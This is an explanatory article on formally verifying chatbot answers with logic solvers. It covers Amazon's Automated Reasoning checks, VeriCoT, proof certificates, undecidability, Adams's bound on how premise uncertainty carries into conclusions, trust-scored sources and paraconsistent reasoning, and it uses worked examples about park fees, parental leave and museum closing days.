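| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "You have worked here for −3 months, so you are eligible." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "You are full-time with 18 months' service, so you are not eligible." |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "You are full-time with 18 months' service, so you are eligible." |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | "You are full-time, so you are eligible." |

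The last three mean that the premises contradict the claim, entail it or leave it undetermined, as in any solver check. "Impossible" means that the premises cannot all be true together. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so an impossible case would also meet the conditions for "Valid" and "Invalid". In the later version of their paper, Bayless and colleagues therefore test for "Impossible" before either of these.

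One example is the Ryanair policy, which denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned the general statement and the exception into two unconnected rules, so for a passenger refused boarding on a flight that operated, one rule granted the refund and the other denied it. A chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, but the checker returned "Impossible" because the rules contradicted each other. It also listed the two conflicting rules, which showed the reviewers where the fault was.

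An "Invalid" finding requires a rule that excludes the claim. Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with three months' service that she is eligible for parental leave. The rule in the table specifies only who is eligible, not who isn't, so the solver would return "Satisfiable". Bayless and colleagues give almost this case as an example of "Invalid", for a policy granting leave to employees with at least a year's service. Most readers would agree, because they take such a policy to mean that *only* those employees get leave. But the solver would return "Invalid" only if a second rule denied leave to everyone else.

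Three more findings cover answers that never reach a definite test:

- "NoTranslations" means that the model couldn't express some or all of the text with the policy's variables. The checker does not test those parts.
- "TranslationAmbiguous" means that several translations of the same text disagreed too much.
- "TooComplex" means that the text or its translation was too long to process.

Most findings include information that can be used to correct the answer. "Valid", "Invalid" and "Impossible" findings list the rules that led to the result, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the proof with another program. A "Satisfiable" finding gives two scenarios, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. Comparing them shows which condition the answer left out.

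A long answer can produce several findings, and the worst one becomes the overall result. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as the worst, followed by "Impossible", "Invalid", "Satisfiable" and "Valid". According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checker only returns findings and doesn't block anything, and the company using it relies on its own software to send the answer, have a language model rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

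### An afternoon at the park for $35.40

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit the park in the low season. The chatbot answers that it isn't. The obvious calculation supports the chatbot, but buying credits changes the result:

| | No credits | $15 in credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | −$15.00 (40%) | −$9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | +$10.00 | +$10.00 |
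| Admission before tax | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Rest of the admission, in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| 10% tax | $3.25 | $3.2125 |
| Final cost | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits, the visitor is 35 cents short. With three blocks of credits, the most the 50% limit allows, the visitor can pay for admission and has six cents left. The credits lower the discount so far that it no longer covers its own processing fee, but they also cover $15 of the admission for $9, and that saving is larger than the lost discount.

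Bayless and colleagues gave the same question to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both approved the chatbot's answer. Their responses mentioned that credits would cap the discount at 25% and ruled out credits without calculating the total. A newer model may well get the total right. The solver searches for any case that fits the rules and premises and still allows entry, without relying on a guess about which option is worth calculating. It finds one with three blocks of credits, so the chatbot's answer does not follow.

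The finding is "Satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor buys three blocks and gets in and another in which the visitor buys none and doesn't. The chatbot's "no" is wrong, and a person would probably say so, because the visitor asked whether $35.40 *can* be enough, and with three blocks it is. The checker doesn't reach this verdict because the formulas treat the number of credits as an unstated fact rather than the visitor's choice. Expressing the question properly takes a "there is", as in "there is a number of credits with which the visitor gets in", and Amazon's rules don't include such phrases. The checker is still right to withhold approval, and the chatbot can use the three-block scenario to correct its answer.

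The published output also lists the final admission fee before tax in the scenario with credits ($38.125) but after tax in the one without ($35.75). The result for entry is the same whichever figure the solver uses for the second scenario, but reviewers of a policy have to look for slips like this.

### Translating the same text several times

The solver can only test the formulas it receives, and in the second stage a language model writes them while the customer waits, with nobody there to review them. Amazon's safeguard is to have several models translate the same text and compare the results. Bayless and colleagues call this redundant translation. It works as follows:

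1. Several language models, three in their tests, translate the question and answer independently.
2. The software collects every premise-conclusion pair that appears in any of the translations.
3. For each pair, the solver counts the translations that entail "if P, then C" without ruling out P.
4. The count divided by the number of models is the pair's confidence score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the finding is "TranslationAmbiguous". Otherwise the solver tests the pair against the policy.

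The condition about ruling out P is needed because "if P, then C" is true whenever P is false. Without it, a translation that made P impossible would count as support for any conclusion.

In the park example, suppose all three models agree on the premises, but two translate the chatbot's conclusion as "entry is not allowed" and the third misses the "no" and writes "entry is allowed". The premises paired with "entry is not allowed" score 2/3, and the same premises paired with "entry is allowed" score 1/3. Neither pair reaches the default threshold of 3/3, so the finding is "TranslationAmbiguous". The feedback shows the two readings and a scenario that fits only one of them.

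With a threshold of 2/3, the majority reading would pass, and the solver would again find it "Satisfiable". But AWS states that a pair below the threshold still adds a separate ambiguity finding. Because that finding ranks worst, the overall result would remain "TranslationAmbiguous", and a company that wanted to act on the majority reading would have to check each finding.

Comparing meanings is stricter than LINC's vote, which compares only the solver's results. If two bad translations both make the solver return "uncertain", but for unrelated reasons, LINC counts them as two votes for the same answer. Amazon's method would detect that the formulas differ in meaning. It also treats translations as equivalent when they differ only in form, such as "not both A and B" and "either not A or not B".

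AWS describes the score as the share of models whose translations are equivalent in meaning, but the published algorithm requires entailment in only one direction, so a stronger statement counts as support for a weaker one. Suppose two models include the low season in the premise and the third omits it. The third translation then means that a senior with $35.40 can't get in during *any* season, which entails that the same senior can't get in during the low season. The correct translation therefore scores 3/3, even though one model mistranslated the text. The incorrect translation scores 1/3, because the other two don't cover the rest of the year.

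This process takes about 5 to 15 seconds per answer on average and makes the checker more cautious, so it approves fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. It also cannot detect a mistake that all three models make.

### VeriCoT and the steps of an argument

Amazon's checker tests what an answer asserts and ignores how the chatbot arrived at it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, check the route as well. Several of them also worked on Amazon's checker. Their system, VeriCoT, takes the chain of thought that a language model writes out before its answer and tests whether each step follows from what came before. There is no policy to prepare. The system starts with an empty list of established statements and handles the steps in order:

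1. *Formalize.* A language model translates the step into a formula, using the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can and adding new terms where it must. If it fails repeatedly, the step is "untranslatable".
2. *Test for contradiction.* If the established statements entail the negation of the formula, the step is a "contradiction".
3. *Test for entailment.* If the established statements entail the formula, the step passes and joins the list.
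4. *Look for support.* If they entail neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. The system translates these too and discards any that contradict the list. If the remaining premises and the list together entail the step, it passes. Otherwise it is "ungrounded".

The chain passes only if every step does. The published algorithm adds an ungrounded step and its premises to the list, but leaves out contradictory steps. Later steps can then pass by relying on the ungrounded step, so one gap doesn't cause further errors, though the chain still fails.

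Feng and colleagues demonstrate the method on the question of whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. The source document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The model's reasoning has four steps.

**"Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob."** The formula is:

> birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

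The list of premises is empty, so nothing contradicts the step and nothing entails it. The language model finds the same information in the question and adds it as a premise. The step now follows, but only because it is identical to the premise, so the solver's test is trivial. The step's support depends on whether the question really contains that information.

**"Charlie is at most 18 in 2023."** The formula is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. So far the list contains a birth year and no ages, and nothing connects the two. The model supplies a premise from common sense, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

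> ∀x, y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x))

For Charlie this gives 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step passes. The words "at most" are needed because he is still 17 until his birthday that year.

One step reads, "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The document's rule is broader and covers everyone under 21. The model adds that rule as a premise, and the step follows because anyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. Without such a rule in the document, the step would have been ungrounded.

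The step "Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023" follows without further premises from his age limit, his home with Bob and the rule, which are all already in the list. If the step had said that Charlie does *not* qualify, it would have contradicted them.

Feng and colleagues also consider a version in which the second step is that Charlie is at most 15. They write that the premise about birth years contradicts this step, but the premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which a 15-year-old meets. By their definitions, the step would be ungrounded unless the model also supplied a lower limit, for example that people are at least as old as the difference in years minus one. Charlie would then be at least 17, and the step would be a contradiction. The faulty chain fails either way, but the right correction depends on the label, because an ungrounded step may only need better evidence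 while a contradictory one must be removed.

### Prepared rules and improvised premises

The two systems differ in where their premises come from. In Amazon's system, most premises are rules that exist before the chatbot writes its answer. The same rules apply to every customer, and a person who knows the policy can correct them once for all later checks. Preparing the rules takes hours for each document, and the checker can't help with questions that the document doesn't cover. VeriCoT needs no such preparation, and Feng and colleagues used it on tax law and biomedical research as well as on artificial puzzles. But each chain of reasoning has its own premises, which nobody has reviewed in advance.

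The difference also affects how much of the reasoning a reader can inspect. Suppose a benefits office put the rule about children under 21 into Amazon's checker, with a variable for the applicant's age. Charlie's question gives only his year of birth. If no rule connects the two, the translating model has to do the subtraction itself and give the solver a premise such as "age = 18". AWS's advice on converting years of service into months encourages this sort of inference during translation. If the subtraction is wrong, or Charlie hasn't had his birthday yet this year and is still 17, the solver treats the wrong age as a fact. VeriCoT writes the same inference as a general premise about ages and birth years, which a reader can examine and reject.

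VeriCoT's weakness is that it requests supporting premises after the step has been written. For the false step "Charlie is at most 15", a careless model could propose that nobody over 15 lives with a parent. This premise is absurd, but it contradicts nothing on the list, and together with the facts about Charlie and Bob it proves the step, so the solver would accept it. Feng and colleagues provide an optional check for such cases, in which a language model judges whether each premise is acceptable.

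## What a passed check guarantees

A claim that has passed a solver's check is true if several other things are true. Written out, the guarantee is itself an argument:

A claim that the user sees approved is true, read literally, if four conditions hold. The premises must be true, and the formulas must mean the same as the premises and the claim. The solver must be right that the claim's formula follows from the others, and the pipeline must report this verdict to the user correctly.

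The first three statements already make the claim true, and the fourth connects it to what the user reads. A true claim can still mislead, so protecting the reader takes one more:

> 5. Readers infer no more than the claim literally says.

These five statements are premises about the check, but "conditions" is a less confusing name, because the check has premises of its own. Suppose a checker has approved the claim that the museum is closed on Monday, 7 December 2026. Each condition can fail separately:

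| Condition | How it could fail | Does a proof rule this out? |
|---|---|---|
| True premises | The website is out of date, and the museum now opens on Mondays. | No |
| Faithful formulas | The museum closes on the last Monday of the month, but the formula covers every Monday. | No |
| Correct verdict | A bug makes the solver report that the claim follows when it doesn't. | Yes, if a separate program checks the proof |
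| Correct report | The claim follows, but the message to the user describes the museum as open that day. | No |
| No further inferences | A reader concludes that the museum opens on the 8th, but it is closed all week. | No |

A proof therefore guarantees only one of the five conditions. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) stress in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, that the guarantee covers the formula, not the sentence it translates. If the translation is wrong, the proof becomes what they call a "confidently wrong certificate", which they consider worse than no proof because it survives scrutiny that a verdict without a proof would not. Chan and colleagues' criticism concerns the last condition.

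The first four conditions support the other two verdicts too, although "undetermined" leaves open whether the claim is true.

### Checking the solver's work

Solvers are large programs and can have bugs. To guard against these, a solver can produce a certificate, a record of its result that a second, much simpler program can check. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes what a certificate contains for each of the solver's two answers.

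If the answer is "sat", the certificate is a scenario in which all the formulas are true. The checker puts the scenario's values into each formula in turn and confirms that it comes out true. If the answer is "unsat", no single scenario can demonstrate it, so the certificate is a proof that the formulas contradict one another. For the museum, the proof has five lines:

1. If 7 December is a Monday, the museum is closed on 7 December. (The rule about Mondays, applied to this date.)
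2. 7 December is a Monday. (A premise.)
3. The museum is not closed on 7 December. (The negation of the claim.)
4. The museum is closed on 7 December. (From lines 1 and 2.)
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

The checker confirms that the first three lines come from the solver's input and that each later line follows by a permitted rule. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the proof, which may have taken a long search. Real proofs can be very long, but each line is still easy to check. Users then only have to trust the small checker.

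Certificates also fit fact-checking practice. Kekatos and colleagues point to the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, which requires members to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. A certificate lets readers repeat the inference as well, but it doesn't show whether the sources are credible.

### Questions without an answer

A certificate protects against wrong answers, but sometimes a solver gives no answer. This is partly because no algorithm, however fast the computer, can decide for every sentence of first-order logic whether it is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in 1936, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains.

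The lecture slides *Applications of Herbrand's theorem* call validity "semi-decidable", which means that some procedure will eventually confirm every valid formula. The simplest one generates all possible proofs one after another. It will eventually find a proof if the claim follows from the premises, but it may run forever if the claim doesn't follow. While it is running, there is no way to tell whether a proof is about to appear.

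Searching for a proof of a claim and a proof of its negation at the same time may never produce a verdict because, as Norrish explains in *Logic and (In)Computability*, there may be no proof of either. For example, the formula ∀x R(x, x) means that everything stands in the relation R to itself. This is true if R means "is as old as" and false if R means "is older than", so neither the formula nor its negation is valid, and neither can be proved. In fact-checking, the same applies to claims that the premises leave undetermined, so the search may never return the verdict "not enough information".

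A solver can often reach that verdict in another way, by finding a scenario in which the premises are true and the claim is false. It can try scenarios with one object, then two, then three, and will find any finite one that exists. But some claims fail only in infinite scenarios. Take these premises and claim:

> Every event has an earlier event before it.
> If one event is earlier than a second, and the second is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third.
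> Claim: some event is earlier than itself.

The claim doesn't follow, because it can be false if the past is endless, but no finite scenario will show that. With a finite number of events, going back from each event to an earlier one must eventually lead to an event already visited, which makes the claim true. A programmer could add a special method for this example, but Church and Turing's result means that no collection of methods covers every case.

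Company policies seldom look like this, and a simpler formal language avoids the problem. The rules in Amazon's checker contain no "all" or "some". Some procedures always finish when the rules use only true-or-false variables, fixed lists, and sums and comparisons of numbers. Multiplying unknown whole numbers by one another brings the problem back. VeriCoT allows "all" in its premises, as in its rule about everyone's age, so it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer in every case. Even a procedure that always finishes may take longer than a customer will wait.

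Pipelines therefore set a time limit, and a solver that reaches it returns "unknown". A full check consists of two searches, so an "unknown" from one of them can still leave useful information:

| Premises + negation of claim | Premises + claim | What the results establish |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | unknown | The claim follows, but the premises may contradict one another. |
| unknown | unsat | The claim's negation follows, but the premises may contradict one another. |
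| sat | unknown | The claim does not follow. The premises may or may not rule it out. |
| unknown | sat | The premises do not rule the claim out. It may or may not follow. |
| unknown | unknown | Nothing |

Only the first row could justify an approval, and only after a separate test has shown that the premises are consistent.

If the software counts every result except "sat" as a proof, it will wrongly approve a claim whenever the solver runs out of time and returns "unknown". Counting "unknown" as "not enough information" is safer, but it doesn't show whether the pipeline needs more evidence or more computing time. Huang and Deng consider only questions that the solver answers in time, so a pipeline needs its own rule for timeouts.

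### Reporting the verdict

A certificate covers the formula but not the sentence a language model later writes about it, which can contradict a correct verdict. Huang and Deng address this by having ordinary software derive the reported conclusion from the verdict, regardless of what the model has written. There are so few possible outcomes that one fixed sentence for each is enough. Wording such as "this follows from rules 12 and 31" is also more accurate than "this is true".

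### Premises that are only probably true

The guarantee requires true premises, but fact-checkers often have premises that are only very likely to be true. The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much of that doubt a valid argument can pass on to its conclusion. He defined the uncertainty of a statement, U, as one minus its probability, so a statement with a probability of 98% has an uncertainty of 2%. For a valid argument with premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C:

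> U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ)

The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This result is usually associated with Adams, but *Logic and Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966.

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) uses a matchbox to prove that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. Two matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, in a box of length 1, represent premises with those probabilities. The matches measure 1.7 end to end, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to lie lengthwise in the box. The overlap represents the probability that both premises are true, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.3, the sum of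 0.1 and 0.2. Further premises can be added one at a time in the same way.

Five premises that are each 98% probable have a total uncertainty of 5 × 2% = 10%, so the conclusion is at least 90% probable. With twenty such premises, the total uncertainty is 40%, and the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 60% probable. The last column below gives the guaranteed minimum if the errors are also independent, meaning that a mistake in one premise doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. For five premises, this minimum is 0.98⁵.

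| Premises, each 98% probable | Minimum for the conclusion | Minimum if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 60% | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0% | 36.4% |

The conclusion's probability falls to Adams's minimum when no two premises are false together and the conclusion is false whenever any premise is. For example, if each of the twenty premises is false in two of 100 equally likely situations, with no overlap, then 40 situations contain a false premise. If the conclusion is false in all 40, its probability is exactly 60%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, probabilities like these are always possible when the premises are consistent and every one is necessary to the argument.

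If all twenty premises were false in the same two situations, the conclusion would be at least 98% probable. So twenty premises from one database that is either right or wrong throughout can be safer than twenty equally reliable premises from unrelated sources. This reverses the usual advice to use unrelated sources, because the conclusion depends on every premise and none backs up another.

### Backup premises and unused ones

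In some arguments, the conclusion still follows when a premise is false. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report being Democrats. The conclusion that *exactly* 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, but the conclusion that *at least* 600 are Democrats holds even if up to 29 of the 629 reports are false.

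Suppose each answer is 98% reliable. For "exactly 629", the uncertainties add up to far more than 100%, so the check guarantees nothing. "At least 600" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is 629 × 2%, or about 12.6, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 12.6/30, or 42%. The conclusion is therefore at least 58% probable. If the errors are independent, the probability of 30 or more drops below one in 10,000, and the conclusion is almost certain.

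Nearly all of the confidence in "at least 600" thus comes from the assumption of independence. Adams and Levine point out that this assumption is about the world and needs its own evidence. A fact-checker faces a similar problem when two news websites report the same claim. If each is 95% reliable and they make mistakes independently, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. If both copied the same agency report, both may be wrong 5% of the time, and the second website adds no evidence.

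Adams also proved a refined theorem that accounts for such backups by giving each premise a weight between 0 and 1. A premise has weight 1 if the argument can't do without it and weight 0 if it makes no difference. If the argument fails only when two particular premises are both missing, each has weight ½. In the survey, "at least 600" fails only if 30 of the Democrats' reports are missing, so each of these reports has weight 1/30, which gives the 42% again.

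Rules that a proof doesn't use add no uncertainty to its conclusion, which matters for large rulebooks. If each rule in Amazon's 1,467-rule policy were 99.9% certain to be right, the uncertainties of all the rules would add up to more than 100%, and that sum would guarantee nothing. But if a proof uses only five of the rules, they add at most 0.5% uncertainty to its conclusion. Amazon's checker attaches a list of the rules used to a "Valid" finding, so a reviewer can see which rules could undermine the finding if they were wrong.

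Adams's theorem also applies to the argument at the start of this section, because that argument is valid. Suppose that a pipeline has a 95% chance that all the premises are true, a 95% chance that the formulas are faithful, a 99.99% chance that the solver's verdict is correct and a 99% chance that the report is correct. The uncertainties add up to 11.01%, so the approved claim has at least an 88.99% chance of being true. A perfect solver would raise that minimum by only 0.01 percentage points. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find, but if they are roughly right, better sources and translations would help far more than a better solver.

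### Consistency is not truth

A different way to catch mistakes is to ask a language model several related questions and compare the answers. Ghosh and colleagues tested models in this way with facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as two things and a relation between them. They gave each model relevant facts from the graph and asked it to judge single statements as well as combinations of statements with "not", "and" and "or". A consistent model follows three rules:

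- It accepts "not A" exactly when it rejects A.
- It accepts "A and B" exactly when it accepts both A and B.
- It accepts "A or B" exactly when it accepts at least one of the two.

The models often broke these rules, especially on more complex combinations. Ghosh and colleagues made them more consistent by training them further on questions of this kind. The models, which included Meta's Llama 2, are long out of date, so how often they contradicted themselves is weak evidence about current models.

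None of the rules depends on whether A is true, so any model can follow them and still be wrong. In one test, a model was perfectly consistent but only 25% accurate, because it called everything true. Accepting A, B and "A and B" every time never breaks the rule for "and", but if A and B are each true half the time, independently, "A and B" is true only a quarter of the time.

The rule for "not" would expose that model, but it can't show that a model's answers are true either. When a model accepts both a claim and its negation, or rejects both, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. When it accepts one and rejects the other, the answers are either both right or both wrong. So if a model contradicts itself on 30% of claim-negation pairs, its accuracy is somewhere between 15% and 85%. If it never contradicts itself, its accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%.

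Consistency can still help improve answers. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's answers about a statement and its negation, each of which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". If one is true, the other has to be false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. When the answers break this rule, the method asks the model further questions about what the premises entail. This improved both models tested, mainly on questions they had answered "unknown" although the premises settled the answer. Questions that the premises leave open still need care, since "unknown" is the right answer to them. According to the paper, a system can also satisfy the negation rule and still be wrong.

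A solver can also be consistent and wrong. Suppose a museum has moved its closing day from Monday to Tuesday, but the solver's database still lists Monday. The solver will give wrong answers about both days, even though those answers never contradict each other.

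## Premises that are false, contradictory or missing

A premise can be false because it is outdated, like the museum's old closing day, or because somebody entered it wrongly or altered it on purpose. The solver can't distinguish these premises from true ones, because it receives only formulas, with no record of where they came from.

### Scoring the sources

Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, describe a checker for medical claims that keeps such a record. Every fact in its database has a trust score, by default the plain average of five numbers between 0 and 1:

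- *Signature* is 1 if the fact has a valid digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. Otherwise it is 0.
- *Reputation* rates the source. Farrugia and Dingli assigned these ratings by hand.
- *Freshness* falls as the fact gets older.
- *Completeness* measures how much of the fact's origin is on record.
- *Corroboration* is the share of independent sources that confirm the fact.

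For each claim, the checker compares the best-scoring fact in favour with the best-scoring fact against. The claim is "Verified" if the fact in favour scores above 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3, and "Falsified" if the fact against meets the same conditions. Otherwise it is "Indeterminate". Only the best score on each side counts, so a large number of poor websites can't outweigh one good source.

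One test claim is that aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a type of painkiller. Another is that NSAIDs are safe for patients with chronic kidney disease.

| Claim | Source | Signature | Reputation | Freshness | Completeness | Corroboration | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | World Health Organization (for) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.765 |
| Aspirin | Wikidata (for) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.402 |
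| Kidney disease | Health blog (for) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.244 |
| Kidney disease | European Medicines Agency (against) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.739 |

The checker verifies the claim about aspirin and falsifies the one about kidney disease. If a solver had been given the blog's statement as a premise, it would have proved the kidney disease claim, so the scores prevent an error here.

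They wouldn't catch the outdated closing day if the museum had signed its own web page and then forgotten to update it. The signature would confirm only that the museum issued the page. Because the museum is the best possible source for this information, the page could easily score as high as the World Health Organization's entry, and the checker would verify a false claim.

In Farrugia and Dingli's own results, the entry on aspirin passed with a corroboration score of 0.02, even though they write that a planted fact would need support from at least one other trusted source before it could affect a verdict. With equal weights, a fact that no other source confirms can score up to 0.8. Signatures help against tampering after publication, especially in a stricter mode that gives every unsigned fact a score of zero. But they can't reveal changes made before signing, and Farrugia and Dingli assume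 that a trusted authority manages the signing system.

The checker also reports a confidence, which is the score in favour divided by the sum of the scores for and against. For aspirin this is 100%, as it would be for any claim with one supporting fact and none against, including the museum's outdated closing day. The trust scores aren't probabilities either, because nobody has tested whether facts that score 0.765 are true 76.5% of the time, so they can't be used as inputs to Adams's theorem.

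Farrugia and Dingli ran the checker on 50 medical claims, using human-written formulas and a database of 98 facts. It verified 30 claims, falsified one and left 19 indeterminate. They had no expert verdicts to compare these with, so the checker's accuracy is unknown. The claims also came from established pharmacological literature, so most are probably true and the test probably reveals little about how the checker handles false ones. The test shows more clearly that the checker is cautious, because it left all 12 conditional claims indeterminate for lack of facts about particular groups of patients. One of these claims was that patients with renal failure should not receive drugs that harm the kidneys.

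### How a contradiction proves anything

Now suppose that somebody adds the museum's new opening hours to the database without deleting the old ones. It then contains both "the museum is closed on Mondays" and "the museum is not closed on Mondays". In classical logic, the kind that solvers use, this is enough to prove any claim at all, for instance that admission is free:

1. The museum is closed on Mondays. (The old entry.)
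2. The museum is closed on Mondays, or admission is free. (From line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is.)
3. Admission is free. (From line 2 and the new entry, which rules out the first half of line 2.)

The second half of line 2 could be any statement, so the same argument can also prove that admission is *not* free or that the museum is on the moon. Logicians call this explosion.

A solver reaches the same result without the intermediate steps. The two entries about Mondays can't both be true, so the solver returns "unsat" for any claim, and a checker that treated "unsat" as proof would approve every claim from then on.

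One remedy is to test the premises for consistency first, as Amazon's checker does. The test has to include the facts of the case, because some rules contradict each other only in particular cases. The two Ryanair rules did so only for passengers whom the airline had refused to board, so a test of the rules alone would have found no contradiction.

A consistency test also finds only the contradictions that the formulas express. A solver treats "safe for" and "contraindicated in" as unrelated phrases unless a rule states that they exclude each other. Farrugia and Dingli's checker first tests whether a claim contradicts the database and gives no verdict if it does. The claim about kidney disease passed this test although it conflicts with the European Medicines Agency's entry. The test evidently missed the conflict, which appeared only when the checker compared trust scores.

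The larger drawback is that a contradiction about Mondays stops the checker from answering questions about ticket prices. Staff can find the conflicting entries in a small rulebook and delete one, but a large database that many people edit may always contain another conflict.

### Reasoning around a contradiction

The other remedy is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 system that places a language model inside such a logic.

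Their logic records the evidence for a statement separately from the evidence against it, so a statement can have both. This breaks the proof about free admission at line 3. "The museum is closed on Mondays" now has evidence for it, which is enough to support line 2, and evidence against it, which no longer cancels that support. Line 2 therefore holds whether or not admission is free, so the contradiction about Mondays proves nothing about admission.

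In this system, the language model supplies the evidence. For each simple statement, it answers two separate questions, whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. There are four possible results:

| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model considers the statement true. |
| no | yes | The model considers the statement false. |
| yes | yes | The model contradicts itself. |
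| no | no | The model doesn't know. |

The software asks the model each question several times and stores the majority answer, because a proof would be worthless if the answer changed partway through. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound and complete with the model built in, meaning that it can prove every conclusion that follows from the premises by its own rules, and no others. The theorem holds however bad the model's answers are. If the model wrongly labels a statement true, the error does the same damage as a false entry in any database.

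They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of 400 factual question-answer pairs, half of them correct. Asking the two questions instead of a single true-or-false question raised macro-F1 by 6.2 points on average. But this method gave a definite answer for only about 54% of the pairs, and the score ignores the rest. The single question had to cover every pair, including the hard ones, so any method that skipped doubtful cases would probably have achieved some of the gain. Asking the two questions also took nearly three times as long.

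Some models produced contradictions far more often than others. On one of the two datasets, with one style of prompt, OpenAI's models responded that they could both verify and refute 59% of the answers, while Anthropic's did so for about 20%. A "contradiction" may therefore reflect a model's tendency to answer yes more than any real conflict in the evidence.

Allen and colleagues also built a database about medicines with 28 general rules and 200 facts, and deliberately made some of the rules false. One false rule is that all benzodiazepines are non-addictive. This rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine imply that Valium is non-addictive. The system drew 712 such conclusions and checked each with GPT-4o. The model refuted the one about Valium, so the system recorded a contradiction. It still concluded from another rule that Valium is a sedative, which the model confirmed.

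In total the system found 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule described as non-addictive. An ordinary consistency test would have missed these errors, because the false rules didn't contradict anything else in the database. GPT-4o's medical knowledge exposed them, and the logic only kept the contradictions from spreading. The test was easy, since the errors were planted and medically well known, and Allen and colleagues call it deliberately artificial. They don't report how many false conclusions the model missed. A person still has to decide which side of each contradiction is right.

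### When silence counts as "no"

A database can be accurate and consistent but still incomplete. A checker that uses the closed-world assumption treats any statement not recorded in the database as false, while one that uses the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

People rely on the closed-world assumption all the time. If a railway timetable shows no train at 10:15, they conclude that there isn't one. The assumption is safe there because the railway lists every train. The usual reading of the parental-leave policy relies on the same assumption.

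If a record is incomplete, the closed-world assumption can introduce a false premise. Suppose the museum keeps a list of special closing days. Its staff close the building for the week of 7 December 2026 to repair the roof, but nobody adds the dates. Under the closed-world assumption, the checker infers from the list that there is no special closure on the 8th and approves the claim that the museum is open that day. Every entry on the list is true, but the inference also depends on the false premise that the list is complete, which isn't stated anywhere in the database.

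Medical databases are seldom complete. If Farrugia and Dingli's checker had treated its 98 facts as complete, it would have counted any claim without evidence among them as false. It would have counted a claim that two drugs do *not* interact as true merely because nobody had entered the interaction.

Solvers for first-order logic don't assume a closed world, although Farrugia and Dingli write that they typically do. Without that assumption, the claim about 8 December came out as undetermined. Many databases and rule-based programming languages do assume a closed world, so the designers of a pipeline that combines them with a solver have to specify where each assumption applies.

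Language models sometimes add this assumption without being asked to. Feng and colleagues give an example from an artificial puzzle about animals. In the puzzle, the mouse eats the tiger, and anything that eats the tiger causes the tiger to visit the mouse. A model correctly concluded that the tiger visits the mouse, but added that "no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT found no support for this and marked the step as ungrounded. The step was false, because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog, but VeriCoT hadn't included that sentence in the premises it collected. After receiving the error, the model dropped the unnecessary assumption and its reasoning passed.

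### The museum on Easter Monday

Most everyday rules have unstated exceptions. Suppose a museum is closed on Mondays but opens on public holidays. Easter Monday in 2027 is 29 March. A solver given only the rule ∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(d)) will prove that the museum is closed that day, which is false. If somebody then records that the museum is open on 29 March, the database becomes contradictory, and the solver can prove any statement from it.

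The obvious repair is to write the exception into the rule:

> ∀d (Monday(d) ∧ ¬Holiday(d) → Closed(d))
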